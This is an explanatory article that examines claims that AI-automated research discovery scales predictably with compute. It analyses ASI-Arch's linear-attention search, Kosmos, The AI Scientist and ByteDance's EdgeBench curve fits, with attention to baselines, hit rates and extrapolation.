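# Judging claims that AI research discovery scales predictably with compute

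## What it means to say that discovery scales with compute

In automated AI research, AI systems do research on AI itself. They propose new ways to build or train a model, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Since 2025, several groups have had such systems run hundreds or thousands of experiments and have plotted the results against the resources used. Some of the plots show discoveries increasing in proportion to computing power. A few papers call this a scaling law, a term from earlier work on how language models improve with size. Whether the term fits depends largely on which quantities are plotted.

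### One pass through the loop

In an automated research loop, AI models propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment, read the score and use it to propose the next idea. A person sets up the task and the scoring beforehand and doesn't intervene after that. For example, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reproduces a short prompt for an agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Under this prompt, the agent thinks of a change, edits the training script, runs it and reads the result. It keeps the change if the score improved, reverts it otherwise, and starts again.

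*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial history of such a run on NanoChat, an open-source recipe for training a small chatbot. Within a fixed time budget, the unmodified recipe scored 0.1618 on CORE, a composite of language benchmarks. In trial 7, an agent traced a bottleneck to the attention code, the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones, and switched all twelve layers to a faster routine. The time saved was recorded in a shared log that later agents read, and in trial 20 an agent used that time to train on more text. This raised the score by 0.0334, the largest gain of the run. The score reached 0.2241 by trial 25, and the remaining 175 trials added 0.0003.

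Five of those 200 trials improved on the best recipe so far. Whether they count as five discoveries depends on the definition. A discovery, or hit, is a candidate that researchers count as a success, usually because it scored better than a baseline, the existing method they compare it with. The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Ning and colleagues also ran their agents on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. The agents' score of 1.0722 (lower is better) was 0.8% better than the public recipe they started from and 12% better than the challenge's simple reference model. Ning and colleagues call the public recipe the state of the art, meaning the best known result on a task, though papers differ in which competing methods they include.

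Full-size training runs cost too much to repeat hundreds of times, so searches usually screen candidates at a proxy scale, using a small model and a short run. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), sixteen AI researchers shared a budget of 80 research iterations on models of about 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and only the best design was scaled up to 1.3 billion. That search and several others studied linear attention, a family of language-model designs whose computation grows in proportion to text length, whereas that of standard attention grows with the square of the length.

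A loop that uses the same score hundreds of times can also end up with changes that suit that score and little else. The usual check is a held-out test, on data or tasks that played no part in guiding the search or choosing the winner. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition strictly. Its system checks one extra test every ten iterations and undoes recent changes if the loop has drifted too far from it. Because that test can influence the search, the paper does not call it fully held out, and it keeps another test that no part of the system ever reads.

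A small gain may also be luck because of seed noise: training starts from random numbers, so two runs of identical code end at slightly different scores. The loops that He and colleagues describe typically keep an edit only if its gain exceeds a noise threshold.

### What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a result from the amount of compute, data, model size or time. The best-known one comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. With model size and data well chosen for each budget, the loss $L$ followed a power law in the compute $C$:

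$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $C_c$ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. A power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, and Kaplan and colleagues found that this one held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. They noted that the line must eventually flatten, since the loss cannot reach zero.

Because the exponent is so small, doubling the compute multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.05}$, or about 0.966, a fall of about 3%. Halving the loss would take $2^{20}$ times the compute, roughly a million. The relation that gave scaling laws their reputation therefore has steeply diminishing returns. Scaling predictably is different from scaling in proportion to compute, and a paper on automated discovery may have evidence for only one of them.

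The law was useful because it predicted the results of runs that nobody had done yet. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes fitting a similar curve, with an added constant for the loss that no amount of compute removes, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to it. Delphi, a set of models from the Marin project, is a more open example. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the Marin team registered a forecast for its largest model before the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run itself.

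Delphi also shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of formula. It used 81 small runs to fit the curve and seven larger ones to test it (*Ambiguous Fits*, 2026). When *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasts on those seven runs, the Marin team's own forecast was off by an average of 0.018 nats, the unit of loss. A standard formula fitted to the same 81 small runs was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. A close fit to past data would not have been enough to decide which formula to trust.

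The original law has held up only in part. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later studies and finds that nearly all those that fit a pure power law get an exponent near 0.05. But the advice that Kaplan and colleagues drew from their fits, to put most new compute into larger models and relatively little into more data, did not last.

Two features of scaling laws for loss are easily dropped when people apply the term to discovery. Loss is the same measurement at every scale, so results from small and large runs can be compared directly. The law was also tested on a new run that was not used to fit the curve.

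### What goes on the axes

Papers on automated research put at least four different quantities on the vertical axis. One is a cumulative count of discoveries. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts linear-attention designs that beat existing ones. Such a count can never fall, and its slope against the number of trials is the hit rate, the share of trials that end in a discovery. Any search with a steady hit rate will therefore produce a straight line.

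Another is the best score so far, which Ning and colleagues plot for each of their tasks. It can't fall either, but it changes only when a result beats every earlier one in the same search. A result that beats a fixed baseline but not the previous best leaves it unchanged.

Some papers report the share of problems solved. For example, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system, in its best configuration, earned a medal in 86% of machine-learning competitions. A share cannot exceed 100%, so its curve must level off even if the system keeps getting better at the problems it has already solved.

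Lastly, people can rate the output. Ratings are slow and subjective, but they capture things that a benchmark score misses. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) lists novelty, validity and impact among the qualities that matter in automated research, and training loss doesn't directly measure any of them.

The horizontal axis varies just as much. GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) come closest to the everyday meaning of compute. Many papers count trials instead, which is a fair substitute as long as every trial uses about the same amount of compute. The count becomes misleading if later trials use bigger models or longer runs. *From Search to Research* (2026), on automated research in finance, counts the experiments that an agent runs in sequence, each building on the last. Other papers use the agent's running time, or the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the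 language models process and generate. Processing and generating tokens also takes compute, which a count of training GPU-hours leaves out.

Converting one of these measures into another can change the ranking of two systems. On Parameter Golf, Ning and colleagues measured 2.26 trials an hour for a single agent and 18.15 for a team of ten specialists. At those speeds, 200 trials take the single agent about 88 hours and the team about 11. The team ends modestly ahead when results are plotted against trials, at 1.0731 against 1.0754, but looks eight times as fast when they are plotted against hours. Each trial had the same training budget in both cases. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), organisations of agents overtake a single agent after roughly 0.4 hours of estimated running time. Several agents working at once can use more tokens in an hour than one does, so the crossing point could be different if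 results were plotted against tokens.

An invented example combines the two axes. Suppose that one trial in ten beats the baseline, by a random amount between 0 and 1 point, with all amounts equally likely. The system doesn't learn from earlier trials, so trial 800 is no better on average than trial 1. The first 100 trials take 1 GPU-hour each, the next 100 take 2, the next 200 take 4 and the last 400 take 8.

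| Trials so far | GPU-hours so far | Discoveries | Records (average) | Best gain so far (average, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 300 | 20 | 3.6 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 1,100 | 40 | 4.3 | 0.98 |
| 800 | 4,300 | 80 | 5.0 | 0.99 |

The number of discoveries rises in a perfect straight line with trials, but its growth per GPU-hour slows because the first ten discoveries took 10 GPU-hours each and the last forty took 80 each. The best gain is almost flat from the first row on, since the largest gain among $n$ winners averages $n/(n+1)$. New records keep appearing but become rarer, because the $n$-th winner has a $1/n$ chance of beating all the earlier ones. Each doubling of the search therefore adds only about 0.7 records on average.

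Real searches can look similar to this. In the 900-trial Parameter Golf run, the first 200 trials produced 16 improvements on the best recipe so far and lowered the score from 1.0810 to 1.0731. The next 700 produced 20 more and lowered it to 1.0722, so about nine-tenths of the total gain came from the first 200 trials. A count of every trial that beat the original recipe would be larger and might well rise more steadily.

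### Three readings of the curves

Forecasters care about the shape of the relationship between compute and discoveries because how much AI can speed up AI research depends partly on how many discoveries extra hardware makes possible. In *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper, the total compute needed grows as the number of discoveries raised to a power $\alpha$. Doubling the compute therefore doubles the discoveries if $\alpha$ is 1, but adds only about 40% if $\alpha$ is 2.

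One view is that discoveries really grow in proportion to compute, at least over the range tested so far. Xu and colleagues interpret their near-straight line this way, and the developers of Kosmos, an AI system that analyses scientific data, reported a similar line for findings that scientists judged valuable. If they are right, the price of each discovery stays the same, and a laboratory can produce more discoveries by buying more compute.

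Others accept that the returns are predictable but expect them to level off. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, fits an S-shaped curve to agents' average best score over time, and *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) finds a curve that levels off in small, fully deterministic systems that search for equations. On this view, a forecaster can still extrapolate, much as Kaplan and colleagues did with loss, but has to expect each further gain to take more compute than the last.

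Sceptics think that the curves mostly reflect how the authors count discoveries and choose winners. The hypothetical search above learned nothing and still produced a straight line. A weaker baseline would have made the line steeper, and seed noise would have added hits that disappear when rerun. Sceptics want the discoveries themselves measured again, against strong baselines and at a larger scale.

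## The case that discoveries grow in proportion to compute

The view rests on a simple model. If a search spends $C$ GPU-hours on trials that cost $c$ GPU-hours each, and its hit rate is $h$, the number of discoveries is

$$N = \frac{h}{c}\,C$$

and stays proportional to compute for as long as $h$ and $c$ stay the same. Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The substantive claim is that $h$ holds steady in real research, where one might expect the easy ideas to run out. The main evidence comes from ASI-Arch, the system that Xu and colleagues built to search for new linear-attention designs.

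### How ASI-Arch searches

ASI-Arch starts from DeltaNet, a linear-attention model designed by people, and uses language models in three roles to improve it.

To propose a design, the Researcher receives one of the ten best designs so far as a parent to modify, and four of those ranked 11 to 50 for reference. It also receives three entries from a knowledge base. Xu and colleagues built this by condensing about 100 papers on linear attention into roughly 150 entries, each describing an algorithm, the situation it suits and where it came from. The Researcher writes its reasoning and the code in a single step, because a separate programmer working from a description can depart from the intended design. An automated check then compares the idea with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. Another check looks for faults in the code, such as a leak that lets the model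 see the text it is supposed to predict.

The Engineer trains whatever passes. If the code crashes, a debugging agent reads the error log and tries to fix the code. A monitor stops any run that trains at less than half the baseline's speed, or whose loss is so low that a leak is the likely cause.

The Analyzer compares the design's result with those of its parent and siblings and writes up which changes seem to have helped. It also describes the design's weaknesses, and that description becomes the search query for the next three knowledge entries the Researcher reads.

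The 50 best designs form a pool from which the Researcher draws its parents. The pool stayed frozen for the first 200 experiments, to keep the early search broad, and changed after every 50 results from then on. A fitness score decides which designs get in:

$$\text{Fitness} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the design's improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and in average benchmark score. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The last term is an AI judge's rating of the design for complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty. The judge rates designs from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, fixed at 10. The system then rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1. A design that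 equalled DeltaNet on every term would get $(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44)/3$, or about 0.48.

A third of the score is therefore the judge's opinion, and its influence grows as the search goes on. Once designs are well ahead of DeltaNet, the sigmoid flattens, so further gains in loss or accuracy hardly change the score and the judge's mark accounts for more of the difference between designs. Xu and colleagues intended this, because they wanted the later search to spread out over many good designs instead of refining the single best one. The pool's average fitness rose sharply over about the first 400 experiments and its growth slowed at around 900, while loss and benchmark scores continued to improve. About 78% of the state-of-the-art designs found after experiment 900 had a parent from before it. Xu and colleagues attribute the steady flow of discoveries to the early experiments building up a stock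 of good designs and the later ones branching out from it.

### From 1,773 designs to 106

Xu and colleagues first published the work in July 2025 as *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Their search trained 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. The team retrained about 400 of those at 340 million parameters and counted 106 as state of the art. Each of these two stages took about 10,000 GPU-hours. The team then trained five finalists for longer at the same size.

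The headline figure plotted the running count of state-of-the-art designs against compute hours. The points lay close to a straight line, and the team called the relationship the "first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery". In the formula above, $h$ was about 0.06, or one discovery in every 17 experiments, and $c$ was about 11 GPU-hours, including verification runs. Each discovery therefore took roughly 190 GPU-hours. Taken literally, the law predicts about 1,060 designs from 200,000 GPU-hours.

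The GPU-hours almost certainly don't include the computing behind o3 and GPT-4.1, the OpenAI models that wrote and judged the designs, because those ran on OpenAI's own hardware. The count of discoveries also depends on how many designs the team chose to verify. Of the 1,350 designs that beat DeltaNet at the small size, the team never tested about 950 at 340 million parameters. Some of those would presumably have passed, so in that respect 106 is an undercount. On the other hand, the published list includes several designs that share a generated name and have similar structures, and each is counted separately.

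### The revision and its sibling

The later version, now called *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, dates from February 2026 or after, because it cites a paper from that month. Its new experiments use GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which did not exist in July 2025. The abstract no longer contains the phrase about a scaling law, but the underlying claim has changed less. Xu and colleagues still describe the growth as near-linear and still write that more compute "translates reliably into more discoveries", and they conclude that there is "no saturation in sight".

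Their plot now has the number of experiments on its horizontal axis instead of compute hours. This makes little difference within the exploration stage, where every design had the same size and the same amount of training text. But the plot leaves out the verification runs, which used about half of the total compute.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, March 2026), a paper from largely the same group, also reports 105 state-of-the-art linear-attention designs. It describes a more general system that the group applied to model design, training data and training algorithms. The 105 designs are the same set. The number of rounds matches, the five finalists have the same names, and their benchmark scores are identical to the last decimal. All three papers describe one search, so their similar counts of 106, 105 and 105 do not count as replication.

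| | ASI-Arch, July 2025 | ASI-Arch, revised | ASI-Evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments at 20M parameters | 1,773 | 1,773 | 1,773 |
| Designs after the first stage | 1,350 beat DeltaNet | 1,350 beat DeltaNet | 1,350 "candidates" generated |
| Designs trained at 340M | about 400 | about 150 | no number given |
| Counted as state of the art | 106 | 105 | 105 |
| Final training of five designs | 340M parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.3B parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.3B parameters, 100 billion tokens |

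Some of these differences matter. About 26% of designs passed verification if 400 were tested, but about 70% did if only 150 were. The hit rate per experiment is 6% either way, so the slope of the revised plot doesn't change, but the higher pass rate would make small runs much better predictors of larger ones. It is also unclear what the figure of 1,350 counts. If it counts designs that beat DeltaNet, three-quarters of all experiments succeeded at the first stage, but if it counts every candidate the system produced, as the wording in *ASI-Evolve* suggests, the first-stage hit rate is unknown. The two papers also disagree about the training text behind a single set of scores, so at least one of them is wrong.

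The revision does add a test of reproducibility. Xu and colleagues ran the whole pipeline twice more, for 120 results each time, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model. The best designs reached 2.52 and 2.43 out of 3 on the unaveraged fitness score, and the areas under the two best-score curves differed by only 0.45%. This is decent evidence that the loop behaves similarly from run to run. It is weaker evidence that discoveries grow in proportion to compute, because Xu and colleagues tracked the best score in the reruns, not the number of designs that passed at 340 million parameters. In one rerun, the best score also did not change between the 20th and 100th results, then rose by the 120th.

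### Is the loop learning?

The hit rate will fall over a long search unless something makes up for the good ideas already used. Defenders of the proportional view can argue that learning does this, because each experiment produces a result and an analysis that later proposals draw on.

Xu and colleagues looked for this by having a language model trace each component of each design to the knowledge base, the system's own earlier experiments, or an original idea. Earlier experiments accounted for 38.2% of components across all 1,773 designs and 44.8% among the state-of-the-art designs, while the share from original ideas fell from 10.1% to 6.6%. The successful designs therefore drew more on earlier experiments, as one would expect if the system were learning from its results. But this evidence is only a correlation, and it depends on a language model's judgement of where each idea came from.

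A cleaner test removes a component and reruns the search. In the July 2025 paper, the team acknowledged that it had not done this for ASI-Arch. *ASI-Evolve* includes such a test on a problem that needs much less compute: fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each setup ran three times. Without the knowledge base, the search started slowly but eventually picked up. Without the Analyzer, it started well but then made only marginal gains for a long stretch. Choosing parents at random also slowed the later stages. On this puzzle, feedback from earlier trials clearly kept progress going. It may do the same for model design, where a trial takes hours and the score is noisy, but that is an inference.

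*ASI-Evolve* also gives a hit rate for a 300-round search for improvements on GRPO, a widely used method for training language models by reward. Ten algorithms beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion parameters, and three of those also beat it in every tested domain at 14 billion. So 3.3% of rounds produced an algorithm that passed the first test and 1% produced one that passed both, compared with 6% for linear attention. The proportional view allows the compute needed per discovery to differ between fields. But three successes are too few to show whether discoveries arrived at a steady rate, and the paper doesn't plot them over the course of the search.

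### Kosmos and findings that people count

The other well-known linear trend comes from outside AI research. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from Edison Scientific that analyses datasets in fields such as neuroscience, genetics and materials science. A scientist supplies the data and a broad objective. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten data analyses and literature searches in parallel, writes summaries into a shared store of results, and uses the store to choose the next tasks. A run can last 12 hours and on average involves about 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code. Because the cycles contain similar numbers of tasks, the number of cycles is a fair proxy for compute.

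Academic groups that worked with the company assessed the output at cycles 5, 10 and 20. The questionnaire asked how many findings in a report they considered valuable or significant, and Mitchener and colleagues report that this number grew linearly with cycles, up to the 20 tested. Human raters can recognise findings that no benchmark would capture, which is an advantage over ASI-Arch's count. But the question does not define what counts as one finding, so raters could divide the same report into five findings or ten. The scientists credited with evaluating the output are also co-authors of the paper, and several supplied the datasets.

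The same groups estimated how long their own laboratories would have needed to produce comparable findings. For a 20-cycle run, the average was 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months across seven estimates. The average about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled. The first five cycles therefore equalled roughly three months of laboratory work, or 0.6 months each, and the next fifteen added another three, or 0.2 months each. If the relation is a power law, the compute needed grows roughly as the square of the output.

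The two results don't strictly contradict each other. A count can grow linearly without being proportional to the number of cycles, because a straight line need not pass through zero. Later findings may also be smaller, or follow more directly from earlier ones. But the estimate in months is arguably more relevant to a buyer of compute, and it shows diminishing returns within the tested range.

Mitchener and colleagues made a second estimate that doesn't rely on the raters' impressions. They assumed a human expert would need 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours for each data analysis, which came to about 4.1 months of work per run. Because this figure measures effort, it would rise with every extra task even if those tasks led to no discoveries, so it can't help settle how discoveries scale.

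Some of the counted findings are probably wrong. Evaluators checked 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for those based on the literature, and only 57.9% for synthesis statements, which interpret and combine the results. Much of a finding's value lies in those interpretations. The paper gives no accuracy figures by cycle. If later statements are less accurate than early ones, the number of true findings grows more slowly than the total count.

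One longer run offers limited evidence about what happens past cycle 20. For a study of Alzheimer's disease, the team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles and produced reports after cycles 8 and 35. They judged the earlier report's discoveries to form a more cohesive account and built the final report around those, although it could draw on analyses from all 35 cycles. This is a single case and concerns coherence rather than the number of findings, but the extra cycles did not give the scientists a better set of headline discoveries.

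### Better papers from more compute

A third result relates compute to the quality of AI-generated papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) presents The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners that takes a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. The system organizes its experiments as a tree, in which each node is one version of the code with its results, and extends the more promising branches. When the team allowed more nodes per paper, the papers received higher scores, and Yamada and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and quality as strong.

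The marks came from an Automated Reviewer, a set of language-model reviews that another model combines into a decision. On papers from 2025, which its underlying model could not have seen in training, it predicted conference decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66%, the same as human reviewers in an earlier consistency study. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. A rising mark from such a lenient reviewer is some evidence of better papers, but a person might not see an improvement of the same size.

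Human reviewers evaluated three of the papers for a workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions. The team had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Only one paper scored high enough for acceptance, and Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

The result supports part of the proportional view, because paper quality improved when more compute went into experiments. It reveals little about whether the gains are proportional to compute, because review scores have a ceiling and nobody knows whether a step from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as one from 5 to 6. Defenders of the view may be more interested in the finding that paper quality also rose with the release date of the language model that ran the system. If newer models produce better research from the same number of experiments, the hit rate $h$ could rise over time, and discoveries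 would then grow faster than compute.

### The argument from human labour

The best argument for proportional growth starts from what used to limit research, and it doesn't depend on any one plot. A person can follow up only a few ideas at once, has to write and debug the code for each, and carries much of what they learn in their head. Xu and colleagues say that finding one state-of-the-art design by hand typically takes months of expert effort. On this account, a laboratory that doubled its hardware without hiring anyone would not have doubled its discoveries, because its researchers couldn't have supplied enough ideas to test.

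Automated loops remove much of that limit. A language model can write another candidate in minutes, and 1,773 candidates needed no person to program or interpret them. Once candidates are plentiful, the number of experiments depends on the available hardware, and the number of discoveries is the number of experiments multiplied by the hit rate. A company can buy hardware in bulk, while experienced researchers are scarce and take years to train. This is what Xu and colleagues mean when they describe research as moving from a process limited by people to one limited by computation.

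AI may even be able to replace the human preparation. In the revised paper, the team had GPT-5.5 assemble the knowledge base that people had originally curated. Across 120 results, the search reached a best score of 2.55 with the AI-made version and 2.52 with the human-made one. The comparison used only one run of each, and the gap is smaller than the one between the two reruns with the human-made base, so it shows only that the AI-made version did no visible harm.

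The argument is strongest where a machine can judge the results as well as produce them. ASI-Arch gets a loss and a set of benchmark scores from every run. Kosmos has no equivalent. Each of its reports contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each, so at the measured accuracy about 15 to 20 claims per report would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that finding the valuable ones still takes a lot of an expert's time. In such fields, automating the generation of ideas shifts the shortage of human labour from proposing ideas to checking them, and more compute adds to the backlog of unchecked results.

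Within AI research, then, a defender of the view can offer a plausible reason for the linear relationship and point to a search in which it held through the last experiment. The range is short by the standards of scaling laws. ASI-Arch's search grew about ninefold between the end of the frozen start and experiment 1,773, and Kosmos covered a fourfold range of cycles, whereas Kaplan and colleagues fitted language-model loss over eight orders of magnitude. But linear-attention designs can combine gates, convolutions and memory rules in far more ways than 1,773 experiments could exhaust, and when Xu and colleagues stopped the search, it was still using its earlier results to produce new designs that passed.

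## The case that returns are predictable but level off

Even if discoveries keep arriving at a steady rate, the best result may improve more and more slowly, as the laboratory-time estimates for Kosmos suggested. On the middle view, this slowdown is regular enough to forecast. The largest body of evidence for this view is *EdgeBench*, a benchmark and study that ByteDance published in July 2026.

### A curve from 38,000 hours of work

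The benchmark has 134 tasks, each with enough room for improvement to occupy an agent for at least 12 hours. Of these, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 are in software engineering, and the rest cover optimisation puzzles, professional documents, machine-checked proofs and games. ByteDance estimates that a human expert would need 57 hours for the average task. Only some of the tasks resemble AI research, but they all give the agent feedback in a similar way. The agent works in one sealed environment and submits its work to a judge in another. The judge runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The system also scores the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent, so the record of progress doesn't depend on when the agent submits.

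ByteDance ran every task on five models: two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model had three 12-hour trials per task. That makes about 24,000 hours, and longer runs and side experiments presumably account for the rest of the roughly 38,000. For each model, the team took the best score so far on each task, averaged it over all the tasks, and fitted this formula:

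$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the average score after $t$ hours, on a scale from 0 to 100. $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which the score reaches half of that ceiling. The exponent $\beta$ sets how steep the climb is, and a larger $\beta$ concentrates more of the progress around $t_{\text{mid}}$. The team calls the curve a log-sigmoid because it looks like an S when the hours are on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, a curve with $\beta$ at or below 1 rises fastest at the start and flattens from then on, so it has no S shape.

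For example, a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.97 closely reproduce Claude Opus 4.8's published scores. These values are illustrative, not ByteDance's own fit. After 2 hours, $t_{\text{mid}}/t$ is 0.4, and $0.4^{0.97}$ is 0.411, so the formula gives $55/1.411$, or 39.0. After 12 hours it gives $55/1.072$, or 51.3. Both match the published averages. Late in the run, each doubling of the time roughly halves the distance to the ceiling. The score is 3.7 points below the ceiling after 12 hours, and would be 2.0 below after 24 and 1.0 below after 48.

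The horizontal axis shows hours, not compute. This difference matters most when comparing models, because running a large model for an hour usually takes more compute than running a small one for an hour.

### Progress as an expanding frontier

ByteDance also offers a theory of why the curve has this shape. The theory treats each task as a network of small steps, each worth part of the score. Finishing one step makes others easier. In a software task, getting a program to run makes debugging possible, and in a mathematical task, proving a lemma shortens later proofs. The agent makes progress at the frontier between the steps it has unlocked and those it hasn't.

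Let $x$ be the share of the attainable score that the agent has already unlocked. The theory makes the speed of progress proportional both to $x$, because unlocked steps help with the others, and to $1-x$, because that is what remains:

$$\frac{dx}{d \log t} = \beta\, x\,(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again near the end because little is left. The logarithm comes from a separate assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required. An agent that searches at a constant pace might then reach successive levels of difficulty after 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Solving the equation gives the formula the team fitted.

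The derivation also assumes that unlocked steps help the remaining ones fairly evenly, without bottlenecks that hold up everything behind them, and that the tasks being averaged have similar midpoints and speeds. If the tasks differ widely, the average may still be S-shaped but will generally follow some other formula. Finally, the derivation assumes a fixed ceiling. ByteDance notes that longer runs might bring new steps within reach, in which case $S_{\max}$ describes only what was attainable over the period fitted. The theory therefore shows how a log-sigmoid could arise, but the experiments don't observe the networks themselves, and a forecaster shouldn't treat the fitted ceiling as permanent.

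### How much the close fit proves

The curves' close fit to the data is weak evidence for the law. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, is at least 0.997 for every model and averages 0.998. But many rising curves with three adjustable numbers would fit such data well, because a best-so-far score never falls and averaging over 134 tasks and three trials smooths out the jumps in individual runs.

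In ByteDance's own comparison, the log-sigmoid had a typical error of 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, and three other S-shaped formulas had errors between 0.398 and 0.404. A straight line against the logarithm of time has only two adjustable numbers and never levels off. Its error was larger, at 0.717, but still less than a point. The team acknowledges that the data can't distinguish between the S-shaped formulas and says it prefers the log-sigmoid for theoretical reasons.

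The choice of formula matters for extrapolation. One of the other formulas, the Weibull curve, is $S_{\max}(1 - e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\beta}})$. With a ceiling $S_{\max}$ of 52.5, a $\lambda$ of 1.17 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.57, it comes within 0.3 points of all six published scores for Claude Opus 4.8. The log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 55 also comes within 0.3 points of all six.

| Hours | Published score | Log-sigmoid, ceiling 55 | Weibull, ceiling 52.5 |
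|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 24 | – | 53.0 | 52.3 |
| 48 | – | 54.0 | 52.5 |

The two curves are nearly indistinguishable up to hour 12. After that, the log-sigmoid predicts a further gain of 3.7 points, while the Weibull curve predicts only 1.2.

In its simplest form, the Weibull curve also describes repeated independent attempts that don't build on each other. To check whether agents were building on their earlier work, ByteDance tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, using the same 12 hours in two ways. One continuous run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. So the agent benefited from its earlier work, and luck across many tries can't explain the whole rise in scores.

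Forecasting tests the curve better than fitting does, because the later scores play no part in the fit. ByteDance fitted each model's curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the run, with a typical error below one point for all five models. However, going from 6.5 to 12 hours is less than one doubling, and the models' average scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. Predicting no further progress would also have been only a few points off.

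In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much more accurate a fitted curve is than that naive forecast. They used 71 tasks in ten categories. Of these, 49 came from ByteDance's benchmark, so the study is not independent of it, and 22 came from AutoLab, another benchmark of long research and engineering tasks. They fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of the runs and used each model's results on other benchmarks to help set the starting level and growth rate. The curves' predictions for the later part were off by 2.31 points on average, compared with 3.10 for repeating the last early score. The naive forecast was more accurate in two categories, both involving building or speeding up software.

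The margin is probably somewhat smaller than those figures suggest. Zheng and colleagues condensed the other benchmark results into five factors, and they chose that number partly by looking at errors on the later scores. When they chose it from early scores alone, the error was between 2.43 and 2.49, about a fifth lower than the error from assuming no progress. Their formula is ByteDance's with the ceiling fixed at a perfect score, so the two groups agree on the general shape of the curve but make very different assumptions about where it levels off.

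To address the worry about short runs, ByteDance ran four models on 80 tasks for 28 hours and two models on 18 tasks for 72 hours. The log-sigmoid again fitted closely, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.993 every time. The 72-hour runs go more than two and a half doublings beyond the main experiment's 12 hours, so the close fit makes a sudden break soon after hour 12 unlikely, at least on those tasks. But the team fitted each curve to the whole run. Predicting hour 72 from the first 12 hours would have been a much harder test.

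Progress on a single project is still unpredictable. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reconstruct the first detected gravitational-wave signal from detector data. It submitted 224 attempts in 12 hours, 27 of which raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. That score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, with the biggest jump between hours 4 and 5, when the agent worked out how to calibrate its model of the two merging black holes. ByteDance found that the error of the fit fell steadily as it averaged over more tasks, so the law, if it is one, applies to large collections of tasks. It could be useful to a laboratory running hundreds of projects, but would be little help in predicting when a single project will next advance.

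### Why individual searches stop improving

The late gains are also spread unevenly across models, which the smooth average doesn't show. For each task, Zheng and colleagues counted the share of models that improved in each period. This share fell from 83% in the first period to 48% in the last, although average scores rose throughout. Part of the fall is expected from the shape of the curve. On ByteDance's tasks, the first period, from hour 2 to hour 4, doubled the time spent, while the last, from hour 10 to hour 12, added only a fifth. Still, in the last period, about half of the models on a typical task used more compute without improving.

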